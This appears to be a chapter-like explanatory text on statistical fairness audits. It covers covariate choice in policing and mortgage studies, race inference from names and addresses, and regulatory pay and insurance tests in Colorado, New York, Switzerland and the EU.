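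Controlling for everything in the records shrinks the gap because they include items such as "furtive movements", which are correlated with race but are weak predictors of whether someone has a weapon. Controlling only for risk widens the gap because Jung and colleagues estimated that 2.7% of the white pedestrians carried weapons, compared with 1.5% of the Black and 1.7% of the Hispanic pedestrians, so risk would justify frisking white pedestrians more often.

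Jung and colleagues showed that the two regressions measure different things by simulating 10 million stops in which the chance of a frisk did not depend directly on race. The regression with all the covariates showed almost no gap, which is correct if the question is whether officers used race. But at equal risk, the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians, because the simulated officers relied on poor indicators of risk.

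The risk estimates are based only on people who were frisked, since police can't find weapons on anyone else. They rely on the assumption that other people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to be armed. That would be wrong if officers frisked people because of suspicious answers that the records omit. Jung and colleagues therefore allowed for a hidden factor that could triple both the odds of being frisked and the odds of carrying a weapon. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of being frisked than white pedestrians of equal risk.

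People can also disagree about whether risk is the only legitimate consideration. A police department might argue that frisks of low-risk people deter crime in dangerous neighborhoods. The last row of the table allows for this by adding the precinct and type of location to L. If that argument is wrong, the row understates the Hispanic disparity, so the choice of covariates matters even with a good measure of risk.

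The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs no covariates. It compares the results of decisions instead of how often each group is approved. If a bank's loans to minority borrowers are repaid more often than its other loans, the bank may be holding minority applicants to a higher standard. But this difference can also appear when the bank applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank approves everyone whose chance is above 90%. Black borrowers then repay 99% of the time and white borrowers 95%.

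### Mortgages that someone else guarantees

Lenders usually justify a long list of covariates by the risk of default, but in much of the US mortgage market they do not bear that risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages and guarantee them against default. They set the guarantee fee using a grid of credit score ranges and loan-to-value ranges, where loan-to-value is the size of the loan relative to the price of the home.

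*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) uses this grid as L. Suppose two borrowers fall in the same cell, but one has a less secure job. Job security helps predict default, so it would be a natural covariate in most lending audits. Here the guarantee costs the same for both borrowers, so default risk gives the lender no reason to charge them different rates. The auditor knows which measures of credit risk affect the lender's costs, which greatly reduces the problem of omitted variables. The design also fits US fair-lending law, which prohibits lenders from putting minority borrowers at a disadvantage because of characteristics unrelated to creditworthiness.

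Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, particularly in neighborhoods with many minority residents. They also found gaps in loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), and estimated that the gaps cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year in total. Financial technology lenders had about the same disparity as other lenders on the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee, but a smaller one on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

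The main criticism concerns Y rather than L. Mortgage borrowers can pay "discount points" upfront, each worth 1% of the loan, to lower their interest rate, or accept a higher rate in return for cash toward closing costs. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, object that Bartlett and colleagues did not directly observe these points, so a higher rate might not mean a higher price.

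Bhutta and Hizmo measured gaps in interest rates with and without controls for FHA home purchase loans from 2014 and 2015. Without controls, Black borrowers' rates were about 0.08 percentage points higher than white borrowers', and Hispanic borrowers' were about 0.10 points higher. With controls for credit score, place, week and lender, the gaps were 0.02 to 0.03 points. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid less upfront, which offset the difference. Lenders offered minority and white borrowers virtually the same trade-off between rates and points.

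These results show that a gap in interest rates can arise without a gap in the prices on offer. Bhutta and Hizmo did not study loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so their results do not show that discount points explain the gap in those loans. They also could not rule out that lenders steered minority borrowers toward loans with high rates and low upfront costs, though they thought differences in borrowers' needs were a more likely explanation. Lenders earned about $130 more per loan from Black borrowers than from white borrowers, because high-rate loans were more profitable.

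Bhutta and Hizmo studied only purchase loans. According to National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance*, an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation analyzed expanded federal data with credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Some minority borrowers paid up to $2,000 more to refinance, and lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants conventional loans more often than white applicants.

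Two choices of covariate also affect this dispute. Bhutta and Hizmo compare borrowers who used the same lender, so their main estimates exclude any disparity from minority borrowers going to more expensive lenders. They found larger gaps in lenders' revenue when they didn't control for lender. A regulator examining one bank would want that control, but someone studying the whole market might not. Bartlett and colleagues' design excludes any disparity that the grid itself creates. If minority borrowers have lower credit scores on average, they will pay more in guarantee fees. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could instead spread the cost of default over all borrowers, so anyone who treats the grid as legitimate is accepting a policy that others might dispute.

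### What makes a covariate legitimate

Jung and colleagues' method reflects the view that a difference is legitimate if it predicts the risk or performance that the decision is about. This standard ties L to the purpose of the decision, and an auditor can check with data whether a covariate meets it. It would exclude the diploma in *Griggs* because the diploma had little relation to job performance.

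But prediction depends on what the data record. If police record more offenses in neighborhoods they patrol more heavily, living in one of those neighborhoods will predict a recorded offense even if its residents behave like everyone else. A covariate can also predict risk only because it reveals someone's group. Suppose people in group a live near dangerous roads and tend to have high shopping scores. The score would then predict accidents without containing any information about how a person drives. A defender of the predictive standard could reply that the insurer should measure road danger directly, after which the score would no longer predict accidents, but this works only when better data are available.

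Another approach is to accept the covariates that the law permits or the business needs. A public list applies equally to every company, and courts or legislators can be held to account for it. It also prevents auditors from choosing covariates to get the result they want. Bartlett and colleagues' mortgage study depends on such a standard, which allows lenders to charge for credit risk but not for other differences between borrowers.

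But the law can be wrong. The US government once denied loan insurance to minority neighborhoods, so an official list from that period might have included neighborhood. Business need can also be interpreted broadly. A high shopping score might identify customers who rarely compare prices, and charging them more would increase profits even if they cost no more to serve. If higher profits counted as a business need, almost any profitable covariate would be allowed.

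A stricter view excludes covariates that past discrimination has shaped. Otherwise, one institution can use a disadvantage that another imposed to justify unequal treatment. Bickel and colleagues recognized this problem at Berkeley, where schooling had influenced which departments women applied to.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, make a similar argument about text written by language models. When they asked six models to invent a US chief executive, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, compared with 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of the population. They argue that accurate workforce figures do not show what mix the models ought to produce, because those figures partly result from unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination, so anyone who uses them as the standard has to defend that choice separately. By analogy,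 showing that a covariate predicts risk does not prove that using it is fair.

It is difficult to decide which covariates to exclude because of past discrimination, since it has affected income, wealth, education, credit history and place of residence. If an auditor excluded all of them, little would remain in L, and the criterion would come close to demographic parity without covariates. A lender would then have to offset inequalities that it did not cause, perhaps by making loans that borrowers could not repay. Zheng and colleagues hold that a measure's history does not automatically disqualify it, and that whether to use it depends on the purpose.

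Causal accounts are meant to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable routes by which group membership affects an outcome. In Xu and colleagues' college admissions example, sex influences the choice of department, which influences admission. They treat that route as fair and any direct effect of sex on admission as unfair. This approach can distinguish a covariate that causes accidents from one that is only correlated with them, which prediction alone cannot do.

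It also requires a causal model, and Xu and colleagues consider the necessary assumptions very strong. Jung and colleagues add that the effect of a trait like race may be impossible to define rigorously. Even a correct causal model would not determine which routes are fair. Xu and colleagues consider the route through choice of department fair, but someone who thinks that schools pushed women away from mathematics could accept the same model and consider that route unfair.

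Choosing covariates under any of the four standards requires further judgment. An auditor can show how much the disputed covariates matter by reporting the gap with and without each one. For the insurer with the shopping score, the two figures would be $30 and zero, so the verdict depends entirely on whether the score is legitimate.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

Even with an agreed list of covariates, an auditor often lacks data on race. US law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, but it also generally bars them from collecting applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so auditors often estimate it.

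The most widely used method in US lending cases is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines the racial makeup of people with a given surname and the places where each racial group lives. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′),

where the sum covers every group r′. The first factor comes from census figures on surnames. The second is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area.

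Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an area contains 4 in 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 100,000 of its white residents. The probability that someone in the area with this surname is Black is (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%.

Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG, also uses first names. It multiplies the term for each group r by P(f | r), the share of that group with first name f. If the person's first name is twice as common among white people as among Black people, the probability of being Black falls from 80% to 67%.

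Both methods assume that among people of the same race, names are unrelated to where they live. This is often false, since relatives with the same surname may live near one another. Many auditors then assign each person to the most probable group, which discards useful information because people with probabilities of 80% and 99% receive the same label.

### How wrong labels mix the groups

Suppose every minority customer pays $500 and everyone else pays $400. Of the people the auditor labels as minority, 80% are minority, as are 5% of the people with the other label. The first labeled group pays 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 400 = $480 on average, and the second pays 0.05 × 500 + 0.95 × 400 = $405. The auditor therefore measures a gap of $75, although the true gap is $100.

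Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, prove a general version of this result. When an auditor uses inferred labels in a regression, each label's expected average is a weighted average of the true group averages, with weights equal to the groups' shares of the people who have that label. With only two groups, the measured gap is

true gap × (minority share of those labeled minority − minority share of the others).

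A larger sample does not remove this distortion. With the same error rates, a true gap of $25 would appear as about $19 and pass an audit with a $20 tolerance. An auditor who knew both shares could recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.75. But the formula assumes that labeling errors are unrelated to price among people of the same race. Otherwise, the measured gap can be larger than the true one.

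### Car insurance in North Carolina

North Carolina's voter records include names, addresses and self-reported race, so researchers can check inferred race against people's own answers. Xin and colleagues used 1.85 million voters from the 100 zip codes with the most voters. They gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their zip code, age group and gender. The premiums came from a website and were for a driver with a clean record, good credit, a 2017 Honda Accord and the minimum coverage the state requires.

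BIFSG labeled 81% of the voters correctly, but the errors were uneven:

| Self-reported race | Voters | Labeled Black | Labeled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 433,825 | 280,480 (65%) | 140,072 (32%) |
| White | 1,238,168 | 82,036 (7%) | 1,126,267 (91%) |

Xin and colleagues report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but this is the share of voters labeled Black who are Black. BIFSG correctly identified only 65% of Black voters. Xin and colleagues also describe the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, although far more Black voters were labeled white than white voters were labeled Black. Their proof that errors must reduce the overall variation between groups requires those two numbers to be about equal.

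They then compared three estimates of how much more each group pays a month than white voters:

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported race, then compared the inferred groups. This removes any relationship between labeling errors and price among people of the same race. Mixing alone would reduce the gap for Black voters by about a third, but with actual premiums the gap was 29% too large.

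Even with controls, the estimated gap for Black voters was larger using inferred race than using self-reported race. With age and gender in L, the gap was $2.55 using self-reported race and $3.26 using inferred race. After Xin and colleagues added the zip code's family income, poverty and unemployment, the figures were $1.74 and $2.27. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the two methods gave almost the same results once age and gender were in L.

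### Why errors can inflate a gap

BIFSG can exaggerate a gap because it uses location, which also affects insurance prices. Suppose two areas have the same number of customers. The north is 80% minority and everyone there pays $500, while the south is 20% minority and everyone there pays $400. Minority customers pay $480 on average and others pay $420, so the true gap is $60.

Now suppose that the auditor labels everyone in the north as minority and everyone in the south as majority. The measured gap is then the difference between the two areas, $100. The formula for mixing gives only $60 × (0.8 − 0.2) = $36. It fails because the mislabeled minority customers all live in the cheaper area and the mislabeled majority customers all live in the more expensive one.

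Names make BIFSG more accurate than this, but in North Carolina it still tended to overcount whichever group was unusually common in a zip code. For every 100 Black voters above the number that the statewide share would predict, its error (the inferred count of Black voters minus the true count) rose by about 22. (The formula that Xin and colleagues print has the opposite sign, but their totals show that they subtracted the true count from the inferred one.) The part of the error that this pattern did not explain was correlated with premiums, even after controls for income, poverty and unemployment.

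The data probably make location look more important than it would in an insurer's own records. Every voter of the same age group and gender in a zip code has the same premium, so race can be related to price only through those three characteristics. Actual premiums also depend on driving records, credit and coverage. Among other studies, Xin and colleagues cite two of mortgages in which BISG exaggerated racial gaps and one of loan approvals in which inferred race made them look smaller.

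### Bounds, surnames and direct data

One remedy is to report a range of possible disparities. Xin and colleagues describe 2022 work by Kallus, Mao and Zhou showing that inferred race is generally not enough to calculate a disparity exactly. Kallus, Mao and Zhou instead calculated the smallest and largest disparities that fit the data.

Suppose that half of 200 customers are minority, half pay $500 and the rest pay $400. If the auditor knows nothing else, the minority customers might all pay $500 or all pay $400, so the gap could be anywhere from −$100 to $100. Now suppose that the auditor uses names to divide the customers into two sets of 100, one 90% minority and the other 10%, and that half of each set pays $500. At most 60 of the 100 minority customers can then pay $500, and at least 40 must, so the gap lies between −$20 and $20. An auditor with a $20 tolerance could reach a verdict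 from the second range but not from the first. The method does not assume that errors are unrelated to price, but the range may be too wide to be useful when names and addresses are poor predictors of race.

BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), developed by McCartan and colleagues, gives a single estimate by adding the assumption that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other covariates. The method can then estimate differences in outcome between races from differences in outcome between surnames.

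The idea is easiest to see with two sets of surnames in one area. People with the first set are 90% minority and pay $490 on average, and people with the second are 10% minority and pay $410. If m is the average price for minority customers and w is the average for everyone else,

0.9m + 0.1w = 490 and 0.1m + 0.9w = 410.

The solution is m = $500 and w = $400, a gap of $100. Comparing the two sets of surnames directly would have given a gap of $80. The method uses location to work out the effect of race, but this does not make location a legitimate covariate. An auditor can average the estimated prices for each group over all the areas, so that differences between areas still count toward the gap.

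The assumption can fail if, for instance, surnames among white customers are related to ancestry and family wealth, and those are related to price. BIRDiE would then attribute some of the resulting price differences to race. Adding wealth to the covariates might help, but it would also remove any racial disparity that arises through wealth, unless the auditor averaged over wealth afterward.

Better data would avoid most of these problems. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold customers' self-reported race and link it to prices without revealing it to the insurer. Until such arrangements exist, they recommend using audits based on inferred race as a guide to where to investigate further, not as definitive measures of discrimination.

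## How regulators and auditors use mean-based tests

Regulators in the United States and Europe have written tests that compare average outcomes after adjusting for some differences between people. The Colorado and New York schemes below apply to insurers, and the Swiss and EU schemes to employers.

| | Colorado draft | New York letter | Swiss Logib tool | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Approval for life insurance; premium per $1,000 of cover | Insurance approvals and prices | Logarithm of standardized gross pay | Average pay |
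| Permitted covariates | Policy type, face amount, age, gender, tobacco use (all optional) | Whatever makes customers "similarly situated" | Training, years of service, potential experience, skill level, position | Category of equal work, plus any gender-neutral reason the employer can justify |
| Statistic | Regression coefficient on inferred race | Insurer's choice, with six examples | Regression coefficient on sex | Difference in averages within each category |
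| Tolerance | Gap under 5 percentage points or 5%, or not significant | None given | 5% in either direction, with an optional target of 2.5% | Under 5% in every category |
| Consequence | Tests of individual variables, then remediation | Justification and a search for a fairer method | Repeat analysis after four years | Joint pay assessment with workers' representatives |
| Status in late 2026 | Not adopted as of June 2026 | Guidance since July 2024, with no effective date | Analysis compulsory for employers with 100 or more staff | National laws were due in June 2026, but some countries were late |

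### Colorado's draft for life insurers

In June 2021 Colorado banned insurers from using external consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that discriminate unfairly against protected groups. External data include credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership and education. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first of its kind. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* sets out how life insurers would test for unfair discrimination.

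The insurer estimates each applicant's race from their name and address, using the BIFSG method, which mislabeled many Black voters in North Carolina. It then runs one regression for approvals and another for the premium per $1,000 of cover. Both include separate variables for Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, so the coefficients compare each group with white applicants. The insurer can choose to control for policy type, face amount (the sum insured), age, gender and tobacco use.

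If a group's coefficient has a p-value of 0.05 or more, testing stops for that group. If the p-value is lower, the insurer checks the size of the gap. If the gap is at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, the insurer then tests the individual variables.

Testing for significance first favors small insurers. Suppose an insurer approves 270 of 300 white applicants and 24 of 30 Black applicants. The gap is 10 points, twice the threshold, but the p-value without controls is about 0.10, so the insurer doesn't have to do anything more. An equivalence test would have been inconclusive for lack of data.

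The premium threshold is also ambiguous. The draft compares a group's premium rate with the average for all policies, which includes the group itself. Suppose Hispanic customers hold half of the policies and pay $1.08 per $1,000, while everyone else pays $1.00. The overall average is $1.04, so Hispanic customers pay 3.8% more than average and the insurer passes. If the regulator divided the regression coefficient of $0.08 by the average, the gap would be 7.7% and the insurer would move on to the next test. Huang and Hooker use the second reading in their Illinois audit. They also attribute to Colorado a tolerance of 0.80 for the ratio of prices, which matches the four-fifths rule but does not appear in the draft.

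The draft also does not name a fairness criterion. Huang and Hooker interpret these regressions as a test of conditional demographic parity, which is reasonable for an insurer that uses the optional controls. But an insurer that uses none would be testing average outcomes without any covariates.

### Comparing coefficients with and without race

The last test is meant to find the variables responsible for a gap. The insurer fits a regression with every underwriting variable, then fits it again with race added, and compares each external variable's coefficient in the two regressions. If a credit score predicts refusals partly because it stands in for race, its coefficient should change when race is added.

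In a linear regression, the size of the change follows from the formula for omitted variables:

φ − φ′ = κδ.

Here φ is the coefficient on the suspect variable when the regression omits race, and φ′ is its coefficient when the regression includes race. κ is the coefficient on race, and δ measures how strongly the suspect variable predicts race among people with the same values of the other variables. Adding race leaves the suspect variable's coefficient unchanged only if κ or δ is zero.

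The draft sets no significance test or minimum size for the difference, so any difference, however small, makes the variable "unfairly discriminatory" and requires the insurer to fix the problem. Nearly every external variable would fail, because κ and δ are almost never exactly zero in real data.

Approvals raise a further problem. The draft calls for logistic regression, in which a variable's coefficient can change when race is added to the model, even if the variable is unrelated to race. Suppose an insurer has equally many Black and white applicants, and half of each group has a good credit score. It approves 80% of white applicants with good scores and 50% of those with poor scores, compared with 50% and 20% for Black applicants. In both groups, a good score multiplies the odds of approval by 4. When the groups are combined, the approval rates are 65% for good scores and 35% for poor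 ones, so a good score appears to multiply the odds by only 3.4. The score therefore fails the test, although it is equally common in both groups and cannot be a proxy for race.

The test can also pass an obvious proxy. The earlier insurer, which charges $400 plus $100 for a high shopping score, has a $30 price gap between groups that comes entirely from the score. But the score predicts its prices perfectly, so adding race to the regression gives a κ of zero and leaves the coefficient on the score at $100, and the score passes. A regression of claims would be more informative than one of prices, because race might help to predict claims even with the score included.

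### Huang and Hooker's correction

Huang and Hooker add the two safeguards that the draft lacks, a significance test and a minimum size. Their main contribution concerns the standard error of the change. If two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. But both regressions use the same prices and almost the same covariates, so a sample that raises one coefficient usually raises the other too. The correct formula subtracts twice their covariance:

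Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′).

In the Illinois car insurance data, this made the standard error 92% smaller on average. At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, for example, the coefficient on risk fell by 12.5% when Huang and Hooker added the variable for minority zip codes. The change was 1.34 standard errors under the independence formula and 15.73 under the corrected one. The verdict depends heavily on the rule:

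| Rule | Insurers that fail, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Any difference, as in the Colorado draft | 34 |
| Significant difference, assuming independence | 0 |
| Significant difference, corrected | 34 |
| Significant difference, corrected, and a change of more than 10% | 16 |

Huang and Hooker give the last figure as 17 in two places but name 16 companies. The 10% cutoff is their own judgment, not a regulatory standard.

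They call the independence formula standard practice and trace it to the Hausman specification test, a common check in economics. But Hausman's test subtracts one variance from the other instead of adding them, and the Colorado draft does not require a standard error at this stage. The correction is sound, but the contrast between 0 and 34 may overstate how much it would change real audits.

The suspect variable in Illinois was state risk, the average payout per insured car, which the same audit treats as a legitimate covariate. The change in its coefficient also adds little information beyond the price gap that the audit had already measured. Every insurer quoted for the same zip codes, so δ is the same for all of them and the change is a fixed share, about 9%, of κ, the insurer's price gap in logarithms. The gap is 0.356 and the change is 0.033 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty, compared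 with 0.294 and 0.027 at Farmers Automobile and 0.087 and 0.008 at Garrison.

The coefficient that Huang and Hooker divide by differs between the two insurers. Farmers has a smaller price gap than Metropolitan but a larger relative change, 22.2% against 12.5%, because its prices rise less steeply with risk. An insurer could therefore get below the 10% cutoff by making its prices rise more steeply with risk, without reducing the gap between minority and other zip codes.

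### What happened to the draft

Colorado released the draft for informal comment on September 28, 2023, and the American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The draft set April 1, 2024 as the date for insurers' first reports, but the state had not adopted any testing rule by June 2026.

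A separate regulation on how insurers govern their models is in force and requires them to describe their testing in an annual report. The state waived that requirement because it had no rule on how to test. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited the waiver to life insurers' 2024 and 2025 reports and required later ones to describe the testing. The state reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the waiver now lasts until the state adopts testing rules. The waiver also covers car and health insurers, which came under the governance regulation in October 2025, as InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports.

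### New York's letter and federal policy

New York leaves the choice of test to the insurer. Its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, adopted on July 11, 2024, describes a three-step assessment. The insurer first checks whether its data or models have a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers in a protected group. If they do, it must find a legitimate and lawful reason for the effect or change its method. If it has such a reason, it must still look for a less discriminatory method that would meet its business needs, and repeat that search at least once a year.

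Alvarez and colleagues list the six kinds of measure that the letter gives as examples:

- the adverse impact ratio, which compares rates of favorable outcomes
- the odds of denial in each group
- marginal effects, or how a small change in a variable affects the chance of an unfavorable outcome
- the standardized mean difference
- z-tests and t-tests of whether a difference is significant
- "drivers of disparity", the variables that produce the difference

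A standardized mean difference is the gap in averages divided by the standard deviation, so a $30 gap is 0.2 if prices have a standard deviation of $150.

The choice of measure matters because the letter sets no thresholds. The bank in the earlier example approved 95% of men and 90% of women. Its adverse impact ratio looks close to parity, but women's odds of denial are about twice men's. Several of the measures compare whole groups, so they test conditional parity only if the insurer applies them to customers who are alike in the relevant respects. The phrase "similarly situated" suggests a conditional test, but the insurer has to decide which customers are similarly situated.

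Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) notes that the guidance does not amend existing law and has no effective date. Insurers need not collect new data on race. They have to test only for groups they can identify from their existing data or infer with accepted methods.

Federal policy has moved away from such tests. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which cover practices that harm one group more than another even without intent. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed these rules from its civil rights regulations for organizations that receive federal money. A regression gap with no evidence of intent is now less likely to lead to a federal case. The order did not repeal state insurance laws, but it told the attorney general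 to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules. States are still proposing their own rules, including a plan reported on December 4 in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026).

### Switzerland's pay regression

Switzerland routinely uses the audit regression. Employers with at least 100 employees must analyze their pay for gaps between women and men, as the Swiss Federal Office for Gender Equality's *logib* explains. The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 24 March 1995 on Gender Equality* (1995) requires a scientific method and requires the government to provide a free tool, called Logib. Employers whose analysis shows equal pay are exempt from further analyses, and the others must repeat theirs every four years.

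The documentation for a software version, *Standard Analysis Model*, gives the regression as

log(pay) = μ + βA + training + service + experience + experience² + skill level + position + error,

where each named covariate has its own coefficient. Training, service and experience are in years. Experience means potential experience, the years someone could have worked, not the years they did.

The limit for the gap between women and men is 5% in either direction. A study for the Swiss Federal Office for Gender Equality called this limit "not scientifically justifiable" but proven in practice. The study also rejected actual work experience, language skills and management experience as covariates, because they could themselves reflect discrimination or would burden employers too much.

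Under the rule set out by the Swiss Federal Office for Gender Equality (2023), until January 2024 an employer failed only if its gap was statistically significantly above 5%. At the usual one-sided 5% level, an employer with an estimated gap of 8% and a standard error of 2.5% would have passed, because failing required an estimate above about 9.1%. BASS (2023), a Swiss research firm, cites a study that put the risk of a false accusation under this rule at 0.2%. The rule was more likely to pass an employer that discriminated, and BASS concluded that the threshold allowed a great deal of discrimination.

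In a survey by the Swiss employers' association and a university research center, 458 of the 461 companies that had used Logib said they were within the threshold (SAV and CCDI, *Ergebnisse der Lohngleichheitsanalysen in Schweizer Unternehmen*, 2023). The survey is weak evidence that pay was equal, because the companies reported their own results and the rule made failure unlikely.

The government has since dropped the requirement that the excess over 5% be statistically significant and added a voluntary target of 2.5%, according to the Swiss Federal Office for Gender Equality's *Anpassungen in Logib Modul 2*. An employer with an estimated gap of 8% now exceeds the limit even if the excess is not statistically significant. Dropping the significance requirement suits the data, because employers analyze their whole payroll instead of a sample. The 5% limit and the five kinds of covariate remain.

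### The EU's 5% trigger

Under the EU Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, employers group workers who do the same work or work of equal value into categories, then report the difference between men's and women's average pay in each category. If the difference in any category is at least 5%, the employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives, unless it can justify the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria or removes it within six months.

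Each category is a stratum that the employer checks separately, so a gap in women's favor in one category cannot cancel a gap in men's favor in another. However, one or two people can push the gap in a small category above 5%. The employer considers covariates such as seniority only afterward, when trying to justify a gap.

Employers with at least 250 staff must report every year, and those with 100 to 249 every three years, according to Compliance Kit's *Pay Equity Audit 2026*. EU countries had until June 7, 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and the first reports under the directive are due in June 2027. Germany was late in passing its law. Compliance Kit mentions a ministry draft from February 2026 that had not become law, while Legal Briefing Entgelttransparenz's *Entgelttransparenz 2026* (2026) states that no draft had been published by May. Until a country passes its law, employers there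 have no national rules for applying the 5% trigger.

### An audit of recruiters and their software

Auditors also use these comparisons when no law requires them. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, software has first recommended 100 candidates to them, but they can ignore the recommendations.

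The outcome is whether a candidate is selected, and the statistic is women's selection rate divided by men's:

| How candidates were selected | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone, taking the top of its list | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 0.854 |
| – candidates they chose from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they then found by searching | 0.876 |

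The first row is hypothetical because the software never contacts anyone itself. Under the four-fifths rule, the software alone would fail, and both groups of recruiters would pass. Kaya and Bogers use the rule only as an illustration, because it comes from US practice.

They conclude that recruiters and software together produce the fairest results. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that recruiters improve on the software. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may differ from those where they didn't. The software's own ratio was slightly higher for the vacancies where recruiters used it, at 0.710. The advantage over recruiters working alone is also only 0.041, although the paper gives it as 0.063.

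Kaya and Bogers call their measure conditional demographic parity, but the headline ratios condition only on a CV being available in the database, so they measure something close to ordinary demographic parity. The mix of occupations could therefore account for much of the gap, as the mix of departments did at Berkeley.

A second analysis comes closer to the conditional criterion by comparing people in the same job category. Women were overrepresented among the people contacted in 13 of 87 categories and underrepresented in the other 74. The mix of occupations therefore cannot explain the whole gap, though differences in qualifications within a category still might.

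### Errors each test could make

The table gives a disparity that each test would miss and a difference that it might wrongly flag.

| Test | Would miss | Might wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado draft | An insurer refuses 7% of Black applicants and 3% of white applicants. The rate is more than double, but the gap is under 5 points. | An insurer treats heart disease the same way in every group, but one group has more of it. Medical history is not among the optional controls. |
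| New York letter, using the standardized mean difference | Minority customers pay $40 too much in one region and $40 too little in another of the same size. | With a t-test instead, a $1 gap among a million customers would be significant. |
| Logib | An employer promotes men faster than equally able women, but pays men and women in the same position equally. | Pay depends on actual experience, and more women have taken career breaks. |
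| EU directive | Women earn 4% less than men in every category. | In a category of six people, one man's long service raises the men's average by 6%. The employer would have to justify the gap. |
| Jobindex ratio | Recruiters contact women as often as men, but mostly about lower-paid jobs. | Most vacancies are in construction, and few women in the database have worked in it. |
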